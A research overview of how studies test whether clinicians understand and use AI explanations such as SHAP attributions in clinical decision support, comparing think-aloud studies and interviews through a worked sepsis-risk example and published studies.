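# Testing whether clinicians understand and use AI explanations: think-aloud studies, focus groups, interviews and surveys compared

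## What AI explanations show clinicians and what it means to understand them

Clinical decision support systems are software that gives clinicians predictions or advice about a particular patient. The earliest, from the late 1950s, followed hand-written rules. Newer ones run a machine-learning model over the patient's health record or scans and display the result, as Gambetti, Han and colleagues describe in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025). Such a model may combine its inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading its code, so developers often add an AI explanation, which is information beside the model's output meant to tell the clinician why the model produced it.

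In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first AI diagnostic for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians order this test, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, much as they would order a blood test. The model takes up to 22 measurements, including blood pressure, temperature, age and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients). It returns a probability of sepsis, one of four risk categories, and a display of the data that most affected the result. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) compared the test with six standard scores and blood tests in 6,027 patients at seven US hospitals, and found that it separated patients with sepsis from the others better than all six. Several of the researchers were employees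 of the manufacturer. This result is about the probability, and finding out whether doctors read the display correctly requires a study with clinicians as participants.

### The main kinds of explanation

The most common kind of AI explanation is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI models. Of these studies, 58 used attributions, including 36 that used no other kind of explanation. The most popular method was SHAP, used in 17 studies, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its output is usually a bar chart or short list of inputs, each with a positive or negative number.

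For images, a heatmap colours the parts of an X-ray or skin photograph that pushed the model towards its diagnosis. Grad-CAM is a widely used way of making one. A heatmap shows location and little else. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the model responded to pneumonia there or to a chest drain.

Example-based explanations show similar past cases beside the current one, so that a pathologist can compare an odd-looking cell with labeled cells. They appeared in 14 of the 82 studies. Counterfactual explanations, used in only 8 studies, state what change in the input would have changed the prediction. For example, one might state that the model would have put the patient in the low-risk group if the platelet count had been above a certain value. Ten studies used if-then rules, and 20 showed background on the data itself. Researchers often combined several kinds of explanation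 on one screen.

Prose written by language models is a newer form of explanation. A language model can put another model's attributions into words, and a reader can then check the text against the figures. It can also give reasons for its own diagnosis. In that case there may be no figures to check, and the reasons may be ones that doctors find convincing rather than the ones that produced the diagnosis. Papers on surgical AI, including the review *Unveiling the Algorithm*, use the term "explanation fallacy" for the danger that a plausible explanation with authoritative wording or graphics reassures people even where it misdescribes the model.

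Doctors seem to prefer explanations that combine text with an image. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about textual, visual and combined explanations. The physicians rated a written report with a bounding box (a rectangle around the suspicious area) best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses from the AI, but this figure covers all the formats together, so it is unclear whether physicians trusted more false diagnoses with the format they preferred than with the others.

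### A patient with a predicted risk of 34%

Take an invented sepsis model and one patient. The model's average predicted risk, across all the patients in a reference group, is 10%. For this patient the prediction is 34%, and the display lists four attributions in percentage points: lactate +12, low blood pressure +8, age +7 and normal temperature −3. The figures add up:

10 + 12 + 8 + 7 − 3 = 34

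The sum has to work, because it is part of the definition. In the notation of *The Explanation Game* (2019), an additive attribution splits a prediction f(x) into a reference value φ₀ and one share φᵢ for each input:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

The reference value is typically the model's average output, here 10%. The four figures add up to the gap of 24 percentage points between this patient's predicted risk and that average. Normal temperature gets a minus sign because some patients in the reference group have a fever, which raises their predicted risk, and this patient does not.

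SHAP calculates each input's share using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with none of the patient's data in the model, so the output is the average, 10%. It then adds the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the output, which can depend on the order. Suppose lactate alone raises the output from 10% to 20%, low blood pressure alone raises it from 10% to 16%, and the two together raise it to 30%. Lactate then adds 10 points if it goes in before blood pressure and 14 if it goes in after. Its share is the average over all possible orders, which is 12 points. Blood pressure adds 6 points if it goes in first and 10 if it goes in after lactate, so its share is 8. If age always adds 7 points and a normal temperature always removes 3, whatever else is in the model, those are their shares, and the four shares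 together move the output from 10% to 34%.

Two decisions by the developer sit underneath these numbers, and the display shows neither. One is the reference group. Against intensive-care patients with an average predicted risk of, say, 25%, the same patient would still score 34%, but the shares would have to add up to 9. The other is what "none of the patient's data" means in practice. The software can fill in a missing lactate from any patient in the reference group, or only from patients whose other readings resemble this one's. The two procedures agree only if the inputs are independent of each other, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and lactate and blood pressure in very sick people are not. Different attribution methods diverge further. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between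 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Many real tools also compute the shares on a log-odds scale, where the simple sum in percentage points no longer holds.)

### The misreading

A doctor in a hurry might conclude from this display that lowering the patient's lactate would cut the patient's risk by 12 points.

That is slightly wrong about the model. Removing only the lactate result lowers the output in the worked example from 34% to 20%, a drop of 14 points. The 12 is an average over the orders in which the inputs can be added, so no single edit to the record has to change the output by that amount.

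When an AI explanation gives lactate a high importance score for sepsis, a clinician may wrongly conclude that lactate is causing the patient's illness. The score describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, and the model has learned from past records that people with high lactate more often turn out to have sepsis. Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen or when the body clears it slowly, so a high value is largely a sign of how sick someone already is. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 AI models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, 64 of which included some form of explanation. They point out that lactate may reflect severity or treatment, and that a high importance score does not establish a cause.

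Doctors have tried lowering lactate directly with the drug dichloroacetate. The review *Advances in the therapeutic applications of dichloroacetate as a metabolic regulator* covers a randomised trial by Stacpoole and colleagues in 252 adults with lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactate. Sepsis was the cause in more than half of them. Blood lactate fell by at least 20% in 83 of the 126 patients who received the drug, but survival did not improve. The patients may have been too ill for the drug to help. The trial also does not directly test the display, because it measured survival and the invented model predicts sepsis.

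SHAP's own documentation includes a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg of the original SHAP paper. They simulated a company's customers and trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription. According to the attributions, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one made renewal less likely, but heavy users both reported more bugs and renewed more often. The attribution for the regional economy did match its true causal effect, because this input was unrelated to the others. An attribution can therefore coincide with a cause, and low blood pressure, for instance, does harm organs. But the list of four figures doesn't show which inputs do harm and which only accompany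 it.

According to *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a 2026 article on machine learning in medicine, readers often mistake features that are important to a model's predictions for causes of disease, and authors may describe them that way without noticing. A clinician who knows what a lactate result means at the bedside might be less likely than a data scientist to make this mistake, but a study would have to test that for a given display and group of doctors.

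### What it means to understand an explanation

Researchers use "understanding" for several different things, and the sepsis display helps to pull them apart.

Perceived understanding is how well clinicians say they understand an explanation. Studies usually measure it with Likert items, statements that people rate on an ordered scale, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven such items, with mean scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper reasonably treats this as a preliminary check, because a doctor who wrongly believes that lowering lactate would cut the risk by 12 points could still honestly give the sepsis display a 5.

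Testing whether clinicians understand an explanation requires questions with right and wrong answers, such as which input raised this patient's predicted risk the most, what the 10% means, and why a normal temperature has a minus sign.

To show that they understand the model, and not just an explanation of it, clinicians have to say how it would behave on a different patient or where it is likely to fail. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish the two and argue that success at reading an explanation should not be taken as understanding the model. In one study they reviewed, most of the domain experts found the graphics easy to interpret and could pick out the major and minor features, but the explanations did not make clear to them how the model reached its results.

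Both kinds of test can miss this misreading. A doctor can correctly read the +12 as the largest share and predict that the model's output will fall if someone enters a lower lactate, but still be wrong about what a lactate-lowering drug would do for the patient. To catch the misreading, a researcher has to ask about the effect on the patient or listen for the mistake.

Use is how the display affects the decision, such as whether a doctor who sees 34% and the four figures orders blood cultures or starts antibiotics, and whether the same doctor would have done so without them. Reliance is how far a clinician's decision follows the AI's advice, and over-reliance (or automation bias) is following it when it is wrong. Use and understanding don't always go together. A doctor may understand the display perfectly and ignore it because the patient looks well, or misread the lactate figure and still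 treat correctly because 34% was enough to act on.

### Ways of finding out

Researchers mostly use four methods to learn what clinicians make of an explanation. In a think-aloud study, participants say their thoughts aloud while they do a task, or just afterwards. In a semi-structured interview, a researcher questions one clinician from a prepared guide and can ask follow-up questions. A focus group is a moderated discussion among several participants, and researchers study both what people say and how they respond to each other. In a survey, everyone answers the same written questions, often including Likert items.

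The widely cited scheme in Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) instead sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. To test a system that helps doctors diagnose a disease, for example, researchers have doctors make diagnoses and check whether the explanation leads to something useful, such as catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare this with how well explanations from other humans help.

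Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, work out the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal property, such as how few inputs a model uses, and scores methods on it. This approach suits methods that are still immature, or model types that human studies have already validated.

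Both the cost of a test and the strength of its evidence about clinical work fall from the first level to the last. Gambetti and colleagues are stricter for medicine, advising against lay participants and accepting tests without people only for early prototypes that experts will test later. The sepsis display illustrates the problem with lay tasks. If the 34% output were hidden, anyone who can add could work it out from the average and the four attributions. If participants were asked what would have to change for the output to drop to 20%, the correct answer would be "an average lactate", but someone who had made the misreading would give the same answer.

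The scheme's three levels do not correspond directly to the four methods. A think-aloud study may take place during real diagnostic work or with a mock-up. An interview in which a doctor gives an opinion on a screenshot involves a real expert but no task, so it fits none of the levels.

### What researchers have measured so far

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and reviewed 82 studies, excluding experiments in which a person secretly played the part of the AI. Most of the studies had medically trained participants, and the average number of users was 34.5. Forty-one studies were purely quantitative, 31 used mixed methods and 10 were purely qualitative. Interviews were by far the most common qualitative method, followed by open questions in questionnaires and think-aloud sessions. Only a few studies used focus groups, observation or ethnography. Mixed-methods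 studies evaluated almost seven properties of an explanation on average, such as trust and usefulness, compared with close to five in qualitative studies and about four in quantitative ones.

The review also sorts the ways of measuring these properties into five kinds. The right-hand column applies each to the invented sepsis display.

| Kind of measurement | What the researcher collects | Example |
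|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | Answers from a fixed set | Agreement, from 1 to 5, with "The display is easy to interpret" |
| Open questions | Answers in the participant's own words | "What does the +12 beside lactate tell you?" |
| User behaviour | Actions, or answers that reveal knowledge | Whether a doctor's own risk estimate moves after seeing the 34% |
| Interview analysis | Remarks that researchers find and label in transcripts | A complaint that a normal temperature should not lower the risk |
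| Metrics | A formula's score for the system, with no feedback from users | How far the prediction moves when the software deletes the top-ranked input |

A quiz with right and wrong answers counts as user behaviour under this scheme, even if it looks like a questionnaire, because it records what people know and not what they think of the system. Thirty-three of the 82 studies evaluated understanding, most often (in 17 studies) by relying only on what clinicians and other users reported about themselves. Only two used questionnaires to test how participants thought the model worked, and one more explored this through qualitative questions. *Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, 2025) also found that mixed evaluations were common, and calls for using objective and subjective measures together.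 In the larger review, 23 studies checked how well people did the task with the system, mostly by comparing their answers with the truth, but only two looked at reliance.

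## Think-aloud studies: the case for recording reasoning as it happens

A questionnaire can easily miss a doctor's misreading of the +12 beside lactate in an AI explanation. A think-aloud study is more likely to catch the mistake because the researcher hears how the doctor interprets the figures during the case, including misreadings that nobody thought to ask about.

The standard defence of think-aloud studies is *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which proposed that people can report what is in their short-term memory, the few things they are attending to at the moment. Saying these things aloud may slow people down, but it should not change how they think, as long as nobody asks them to justify themselves.

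### What people can put into words

Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at once. People have to retrieve older material from long-term memory before reporting it, which takes effort and sometimes brings back the wrong thing. They cannot report steps that never passed through short-term memory. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the 315 (7 × 45) they calculated on the way to 765, but someone who adds 3 and 4 can report only the 7.

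Ericsson and Simon sort spoken reports into three levels by how much extra work they take. At Level 1, people say words that are already in their heads. At Level 2, they put into words something they hold in another form, such as the shape of a falling blood-pressure curve. This takes longer but should not change the order of their thoughts. At Level 3, they filter, explain or justify, which requires thoughts they would not otherwise have had, and those thoughts can change what they do next. Researchers who tell clinicians to think aloud are asking for Levels 1 and 2. If they interrupt a case to ask "Why did you choose that?", they are asking for Level 3.

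The experiments available in 1980 mostly fitted this account. In one by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith had people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs, and those people needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. In the experiment closest to medicine, clinical psychologists made two rounds of judgments. In the second round, some of them explained their judgments to an experimenter, who asked for more explanation whenever a case seemed to need it. They took two or three times as long as the silent group and, based on their judgments, seem to have weighed the information differently than in the first round.

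Researchers can use what people say about their own minds without having to believe it. Ericsson and Simon treat a remark as data, like a response time or an eye movement, and ask what kind of thinking would have produced it, so it matters how the researcher got the remark. If a doctor answers yes to "Did you take the lactate figure into account?", the answer is weak evidence, because it is easy to say yes whatever happened. The evidence is much stronger if the doctor says, unasked, that lactate matters most here.

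### How a session runs

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) followed the procedure closely in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*. They tested a system that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return after treatment. For each patient, the screen showed a relapse score, such as 61%, and an example-based explanation, which set the patient's details beside those of a few earlier patients who had most influenced the prediction. An oncologist outside the study picked one straightforward case and one complex case, and the researchers mocked up the screen for each.

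Each session took place over a video call and began with a neutral instruction to the oncologists to voice everything they would say to themselves while looking at the screen. Two practice tasks followed. In one, the oncologists voiced the thoughts behind their choice of shoes that morning. The researchers wanted thoughts such as "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes". They told participants that they did not want analysis of those thoughts, such as saying that one had chosen brown shoes because rain would not mark them. A one-minute video then introduced the system's purpose, but not how the algorithm works or which variables the screen shows. A fuller introduction might well have cleared up the confusion that the researchers hoped to observe.

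The researchers revealed the first patient's screen in two stages. They showed the score alone, said that it came from an AI system, and asked what the oncologist was thinking. Then they added the explanation and asked again, which let them tell reactions to the score from reactions to the explanation. They showed the second patient's screen all at once. If an oncologist fell silent, the researchers reminded them to keep talking.

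Afterwards they transcribed the audio and analysed it by thematic analysis, labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. Two researchers each read half of the transcripts and marked recurring ideas. They agreed on a set of labels with a senior colleague, then applied it to every transcript together. Where they disagreed about a remark, they reread its context and checked the tone with whoever had run that session.

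The think-aloud sessions lasted between 13 and 18 minutes each, so the researchers had under three hours of recordings from the whole group. Few methods take so little of busy doctors' time, though transcribing and labelling the recordings takes far longer than the sessions.

### Speaking during the task or just after it

Ericsson and Simon call speech during the task "concurrent" and speech after it "retrospective". Doctors cannot always manage concurrent speech, for example when they have doubts about a risk score while talking to the patient's family. In such cases a researcher can ask for an account as soon as the task is over.

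A retrospective account of a short task is often good, because some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory and the rest are easy to retrieve. Accounts get worse with delay, and worse still when the researcher asks about habits. A doctor asked "What went through your mind with this patient?" can recall a particular case, but a doctor asked "How do you use these scores?" has to generalize, and may do so from what good doctors are supposed to do.

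Even an account given right after a task tends to be tidier than the thinking it describes. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1937 study by Durkin in which people solved block puzzles aloud. Some reported sudden insights, but the recordings always contained the steps that had led up to them. Similarly, a doctor might be puzzled by the minus sign beside a normal temperature and work it out ten seconds later. The doctor will probably voice that confusion while thinking aloud but leave it out of an account given afterwards, even though it may be the most useful part of the recording for a developer.

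### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

Anjara and colleagues invited 20 oncologists at a Madrid hospital, and 11 agreed to take part. The researchers excluded one who had helped develop the model, leaving 10.

Most participants found the score clear by itself, but not sufficient. Once the explanation appeared, seven of the 10 said that it confused or misled them, and only three understood the approach. Many thought that the score was based on the two or three example patients on the screen, even though both screens stated that the prediction drew on more than 1,000. One oncologist asked whether the system had compared the patient with these two people or with a bigger group, and doubted that anyone could predict a relapse from so few. Another mistook the table for a copy of the hospital record and wanted to know which variables raised the risk. There were exceptions, including one participant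 who found everything clearer with the examples.

After each session the researchers asked five yes/no questions, such as whether the system was confusing, and they report the answers together with the themes from the transcripts. The figure of seven in 10 probably comes largely from those questions. It is also only a rough guide to oncologists in general, because it comes from 10 people in a single department. The recordings also show why the doctors were confused, which gives developers something to act on. The doctors misunderstood where the number came from, and a screen that showed less about the similar patients and more about the whole group might have helped.

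Several oncologists also wanted to edit the inputs and watch the score change, for instance to see what a particular chemotherapy would do. The researchers considered this a reasonable request for a future version. However, a "what if" button on a model that only predicts relapse could lead clinicians to the same mistake as the +12.

Before the think-aloud sessions, the developers had met several times with two oncologists, and continued by email, to list the variables that the system should include. The list was long, ranging from tumour stage to packets of cigarettes a year. Nobody formally asked for a particular way of showing the model's accuracy (it was right for 68% of 200 test patients), but the think-aloud sessions convinced the developers that accuracy and the size and selection of the patient group were essential context. In the earlier consultations, the developers had asked what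 should go into the system but had not watched a doctor respond to a prediction, and people have trouble listing needs that they have not yet run into.

Anjara and colleagues conclude that thinking aloud guided the design much better than months of meetings had. The comparison is uneven, because the think-aloud sessions involved ten oncologists looking at a mock-up screen, while the meetings involved two oncologists and no screen. An ordinary interview with the same mock-up might have revealed much of the same confusion. Thinking aloud has a clearer advantage in letting the oncologists choose the topics, so the researchers could hear about misunderstandings they had not suspected.

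### Treatment advice that clinicians half follow

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) had clinicians make decisions, whereas the doctors in the Madrid study only had to react to a screen. The participants were 24 intensive care clinicians from an academic hospital system in the eastern United States: 15 senior physicians, three fellows in training and six advanced practice providers (a role that includes nurse practitioners). The AI was a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, an older and much-criticised system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states according to their readings, then picks whichever of 25 dose combinations has the best estimated survival in past records.

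Each clinician thought aloud while working through four real, anonymised patient cases. The first case had no AI support, the second included a sentence of AI advice, the third included the advice and a SHAP chart, and the fourth included the advice and a bar chart of five possible treatments, coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressors. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

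Judging by the decisions and ratings alone, the explanations seem to have pleased clinicians without affecting their choices. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the bare sentence. But they made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

Clinicians' behavior in the 12.6 hours of recordings was more complicated. The researchers drew up 23 codes for what clinicians did with the advice, and two researchers coded every case. The team then grouped clinicians who behaved alike.

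| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts and rejected others; in 18 of 36 decisions the AI had no visible influence |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely in three of nine decisions, mostly when unsure, and set it aside in the rest |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it in all six decisions |

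A record of final choices describes the largest group poorly. One clinician did not object to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if they failed, and the form had no option for delaying it. Another had already decided to give fluid and was glad to let the AI set the amount. Others objected to the doses. The third of the system's five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A developer would want to know that the advice failed because of the size of a dose category, but an acceptance rate does not show this.

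The recordings also revealed a misunderstanding of the SHAP chart, which showed why the model had placed a patient in a particular state but not why it preferred one treatment to another in that state. Two clinicians seem to have read the chart as a reason for the treatment. One asked why a low blood urea nitrogen (a kidney measurement) should lead to fluids and not vasopressors, found no answer and went against the AI. The other had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, did not see that measurement on the chart, and spent effort guessing where the recommendation came from. This misunderstanding is natural, and a usefulness rating does not reveal it.

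The study has weaknesses typical of its kind. All participants saw the four versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences in the ratings. The cases were unusually contentious, so we can't safely conclude that half of intensive care clinicians negotiate with AI advice in general. The seven participants who ignored the AI said nothing about it in three of their 21 decisions, but it may still have affected them.

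### Do people know why they decide?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is arguably the best-known challenge to collecting people's accounts of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their view, people who are asked why they did something offer a plausible theory of what would cause such behaviour, and their answer is correct only if that theory happens to be correct.

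In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most got stuck until Maier brushed past and set one cord swinging, and then they soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint before he swung the cord, and they all credited the useless hint.

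A study of estimates is more worrying for medical AI. Sixty students guessed how people would behave on average in several experiments, and some of them first learned how one person had behaved. This moved some guesses strongly towards that person's behaviour and left others unchanged, yet the students reported the same moderate reliance on it every time. A doctor who says "I didn't really use the 34%" may know no better how much it influenced them.

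Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these questions were a poor way to find out what people had thought, because they were asked after the event, often with a "why" that invited theories, and often about things that nobody had attended to. A shopper cannot remember an effect of position that she never noticed. Nisbett and Wilson themselves grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach, which is roughly what a think-aloud recording contains. In Maier's experiment, everyone who described the solution as coming in several steps mentioned the hint. That answers part of the objection, but it does not explain why people credited the useless hint.

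Researchers still disagree about how well people can report what drove their decisions. In experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness, people justify choosing a face they had rejected, yet as *People confabulate with high confidence* points out, other experiments find reasonable access to what drove a decision. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, then say how much weight they had given to each. The reported weights agreed well with those a statistical model estimated from the choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of them. The relevant factors were listed on the screen, which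 makes the task more like reading a SHAP chart than comparing stockings, although the participants were choosing what they liked and had no diagnosis to get right.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that introspection was only ever supposed to give access to the deciding. Think-aloud researchers can accept that distinction. A recording can show that a doctor noticed the 34%, compared it with an earlier impression and hesitated. Whether the doctor would have ordered antibiotics without the 34% is a question about causes, and answering it requires a comparison with cases where the number is missing.

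### Does talking change the work?

If talking changed how well doctors read a display, a recording would not show how they normally read it. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no effect on performance distinguishable from zero (r = −0.03, where 0 means no difference), in either visual or non-visual tasks. Describing or explaining one's thoughts did change performance, usually for the better. All the procedures tended to make the task take longer.

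Ericsson is a founder of the method and co-wrote the meta-analysis, so he was testing his own prediction. Still, its results count against the common practice of repeatedly asking participants to explain themselves during a "think-aloud" session. If explaining makes people better at a task, a doctor who has to explain a display may read it more carefully than a doctor alone with it at three in the morning, and the study would then make the display look clearer than it is.

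Some experiments found that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) replied that such experiments demand particular descriptions, whereas thinking aloud lets people say whatever comes to mind. Researchers are still studying how thinking aloud affects tasks that resemble office work more than puzzles. *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026) examines people who look for information and piece it together, much as a doctor does with an unfamiliar screen. Neither the Madrid study nor the one in intensive care had a silent group, so applying the average from Fox and colleagues to clinicians reading AI explanations remains an assumption.

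Thinking aloud slows people down, which matters more in medicine than in most laboratories. An extra half-minute is harmless with a written case, but the method is unsuitable for studying what doctors notice on a screen in the first five seconds of an emergency.

### What stays unsaid

A radiologist may recognise a collapsed lung at a glance. According to Ericsson and Simon, recognition can take as little as a twentieth of a second and puts only its result into short-term memory. Long practice makes other skills similarly automatic, so a novice can list steps that an expert no longer notices taking. Ericsson and Simon mention that chess grandmasters often leave out the observation that led them to a move. A radiologist looking at a heatmap might compare the coloured patch with the shadow underneath but say only "yes, that's it", and the transcript would not show the comparison.

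No reply fully answers this objection. It applies most strongly to images, and much less to a display of four labelled numbers, because few doctors have practised reading such a display until it became automatic. For scans, researchers can record eye movements as well as speech. Eye movements show where a person looked, though not what they concluded.

People also go quiet under a heavy mental load, so the most difficult moments of a case may leave the least complete record, and reminders to keep talking have limited effect. Anjara and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where oncologists had to read a dense new screen and narrate at the same time. Showing the score first and adding the explanation later eased the load somewhat. A retrospective account straight after a difficult case can fill some of the gaps, if the researcher keeps it separate from the concurrent record.

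The Madrid sessions also took place in English, though the doctors mostly worked in Spanish. The researchers let them answer in Spanish, and two did. *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking* (Godfroid and Spino, 2015) is somewhat reassuring. Advanced learners of English read short texts while thinking aloud, while having their eye movements recorded, or in silence, and thinking aloud did not affect how well they understood the texts. This leaves open whether people say as much in a second language as in their first. A doctor with a subtle doubt about a comparison group may say only "it's confusing". The obvious remedy is to run the sessions in the language the doctors work in and translate the transcripts.

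### The sepsis display, read aloud

A researcher studying the invented sepsis display would show the doctor the patient's record, then the 34%, then the four attributions, so that each remark follows what has just appeared. The task should also be one in which the misreading could affect the doctor's decisions, so the researcher would ask for a plan for the next six hours of care rather than an opinion of the screen.

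With luck, a doctor says something like "twelve points of this is lactate, so if we get that down she's at twenty-two", revealing the whole misreading, including the arithmetic, without being asked. A colleague might look at the same screen and say "lactate's high, pressure's low, cultures and antibiotics now". This is a sensible plan, but it doesn't show how the speaker read the +12.

Remarks between these two are harder to classify. "Let's get that lactate down" sounds like the mistake, but doctors often repeat a lactate test to see whether treatment is working, and the speaker may mean only that the patient should improve. The researchers need a rule before they start coding, for example that a remark counts only if it links lowering the lactate itself to a lower risk. Even with a good rule, the count gives only the minimum number of doctors who made the mistake, because some will make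 it without saying so.

Interrupting to ask what the +12 means makes the doctor explain the figure, and in doing so the doctor may notice a mistake that would have gone into the plan on the ward. It is better to ask about lactate after the doctor has finished the last patient, so that the question cannot influence what the doctor looks for in the next case.

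## Individual interviews: the case for asking clinicians to explain themselves

An interviewer asks the doctor what she made of the display and why, and what would happen to it on a busy ward, then follows up her answers, whereas a researcher running a think-aloud study tries not to intervene. Ericsson and Simon would put most of these interview questions at Level 3, because they make people explain and justify. Advocates of interviews can accept this. A doctor may be partly guessing when she explains why she made a decision, but she doesn't need introspection to know that her hospital's records are often out of date, or that she has no time to study a chart at three in the morning.

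### How an interview runs

The guide sets the topics of an interview but leaves the interviewer free to change their order. For their guide in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) turned a questionnaire about how satisfied people are with an explanation into seven open questions, each with optional follow-ups. The questions covered comprehension, level of detail, completeness, guidance for action, usefulness, accuracy and trust. For example, the interviewer could follow the question about completeness by asking what a complete explanation would look like.

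Several of these questions ask how much the explanation helps the clinician, which assumes that it helps at least a little. "What does this chart tell you about the patient?" assumes less, and the interviewer can check whether the answer is correct.

Most interviewers also show a patient case and a prototype. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, first asked clinicians about their experience and general views, then about trust, and finally showed them two patient cases on a prototype screen. This order stops the prototype from influencing the general answers. They also tried the interview guide on one participant and revised it before continuing.

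Afterwards, researchers usually carry out a thematic analysis or something similar, with more than one person reading the transcripts. Haas and colleagues used the seven topics as ready-made labels and added new ones as they read. Two researchers independently labelled eight of the 15 transcripts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled their differences and divided up the other seven. In the Australian team, one researcher labelled each transcript, a second checked the labels, and they discussed disagreements until they resolved them.

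Journal reviewers often ask for an agreement score. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, argue that qualitative studies don't need one and that it can mislead, because it favours consistent labels over ones that fit. Discussion between colleagues has a similar weakness, because two people who share an assumption will agree about it however long they talk.

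Two Dutch papers show how much interview findings depend on the researchers' question. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts about what clinicians need to know about an AI tool. They found four themes: the patients the model was trained on, clinically meaningful performance figures, warnings and limits, and accessible design. Some of the same researchers then reread the transcripts for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), using ideas from the social study of science, and organised them around five different concepts. One clinician's remark that some people in their sixties function like people over 70 appears under warnings and limits in the first paper and under "tinkering" in the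 second. Both readings are reasonable, but a developer would take a different list of things to fix from each paper.

### What clinicians want an explanation for

The strongest argument for interviews is that clinicians bring up things nobody thought to ask about. The Dutch interviews were about information, but some clinicians described how they experiment with AI tools. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient would respond to the planned treatment. The instinct is sensible, but the model learned from people's real ages, so its prediction for a 70-year-old may not hold for a fit 80-year-old. A survey would not have found this unless its designers had already suspected it. Developers who know about the trick can warn against it or add a measure of fitness to the model.

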